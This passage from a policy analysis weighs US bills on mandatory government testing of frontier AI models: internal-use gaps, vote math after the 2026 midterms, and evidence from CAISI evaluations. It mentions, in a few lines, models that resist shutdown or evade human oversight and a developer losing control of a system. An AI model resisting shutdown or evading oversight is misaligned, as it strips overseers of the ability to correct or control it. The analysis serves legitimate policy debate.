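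The bill would largely not affect Chinese open models. The US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate proposal from two years earlier, covered sufficiently large models that were accessible to users in the United States, wherever they came from. That definition would include a model published in Beijing, but officials would have no developer to question and no way to recall the files. Gottheimer has a separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, that would keep Chinese models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies could still use them. Opponents of mandatory review can therefore fairly object that American developers of open models would face a delay that their Chinese competitors avoid. This is also a reason to keep the covered category small, so that only models well beyond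 what China has already published have to wait.

The gap for internal use is more serious, because a review that begins shortly before release comes too late to prevent an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. The American AI Security Act applies before release or deployment, and Gottheimer has said it aims to examine models "before they’re deployed". Commerce might interpret "deployment" broadly enough to include heavy use by a developer's own staff, but a company would have good grounds to object.

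Other bills come closer to addressing this problem. Moran's would require reports when a model resists shutdown or evades human oversight, apparently whether or not the developer has released it. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. By contrast, the bill linked to Anthropic expressly denies agencies the power to suspend development or internal use on their own authority. A developer that has lost control of a system in its own data center might be the least willing to accept help, and under that bill it might also be the hardest to compel.

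### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November, and Trump responded by promising to veto their legislation (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then expires, including the American AI Security Act, which its sponsors would have to reintroduce.

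A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so a testing bill supported by every Democrat would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives with full attendance. Even with every Democrat in favor, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wants much stricter rules than Gottheimer does. He thinks some AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that an override would be "pretty hard", or would mean weakening the rules until they did little.

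Public opinion helps the sponsors less than the election result suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many of them may have had electricity bills in mind. Voters who oppose a new data center do not necessarily want the NSA to test models.

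The sponsors could lose the Republican votes they need if their bill leaves most state laws in place. In their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan offered Republicans a three-year ban on state laws about AI development in return for federal duties on companies. The House Democrats' AI commission, which Gottheimer co-chairs, declined to support it, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Trahan's post-midterm revision of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. With a large majority, Democrats have less reason to trade away state laws, but without that trade, Republicans who dislike both state and federal regulation get nothing in return for voting for federal rules.

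Sponsors could also attach testing rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. House leaders of both parties already supported adding chip export restrictions to the 2027 version, but mandatory testing has far less support. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to fund CAISSI properly, which would be an easier request and would improve voluntary testing whether or not testing became mandatory.

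Rivalries between House committees could further slow legislation on mandatory testing. House leaders sent the American AI Security Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee, and each would want its own changes. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected next speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. On 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) was still describing what Democrats intended to do. No mandatory testing bill appears to have become law by then.

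### Evidence that would bear on the dispute

Both sides are guessing about how developers behave when testers ask for something inconvenient. The government must already know a good deal about this, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Without naming the models, it could publish a short record of each evaluation showing how many days testers had, whether the developer turned its safeguards off, how many serious problems testers found, and how many of those the developer fixed before release.

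A record of refusals would most strengthen Gottheimer's case for mandatory testing, but no developer is publicly known to have refused a CAISI request for access to a model. This supports keeping testing voluntary, though less than it seems to, because testers who depend on developers' goodwill may request only the access they expect to get. Developers may also be cooperating because they fear a law. Meta had no agreement in May, but that would be evidence of refusal only if officials had asked for one.

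When testing misses a danger, the case for compulsory access depends on how much access the testers had. Suppose a model passes its tests and later helps criminals shut down a water utility. If the developer had given testers only a restricted version for three days, the failure would support compulsory access. If they had the full model for 30 days and still missed the ability, a law guaranteeing 30 days would not have prevented the attack, and the money would be better spent on improving the tests.

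In the two known cases where the government affected a release, OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 Sol because officials asked it to, while Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after the Commerce Department ordered it to. Neither case shows what a company would do if testers found something dangerous, its own engineers agreed, and a competitor was about to launch.

House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. This is only a request until January, when Democratic-led committees can subpoena incident records from the companies and testing records from Commerce, whether or not any of the bills passes.
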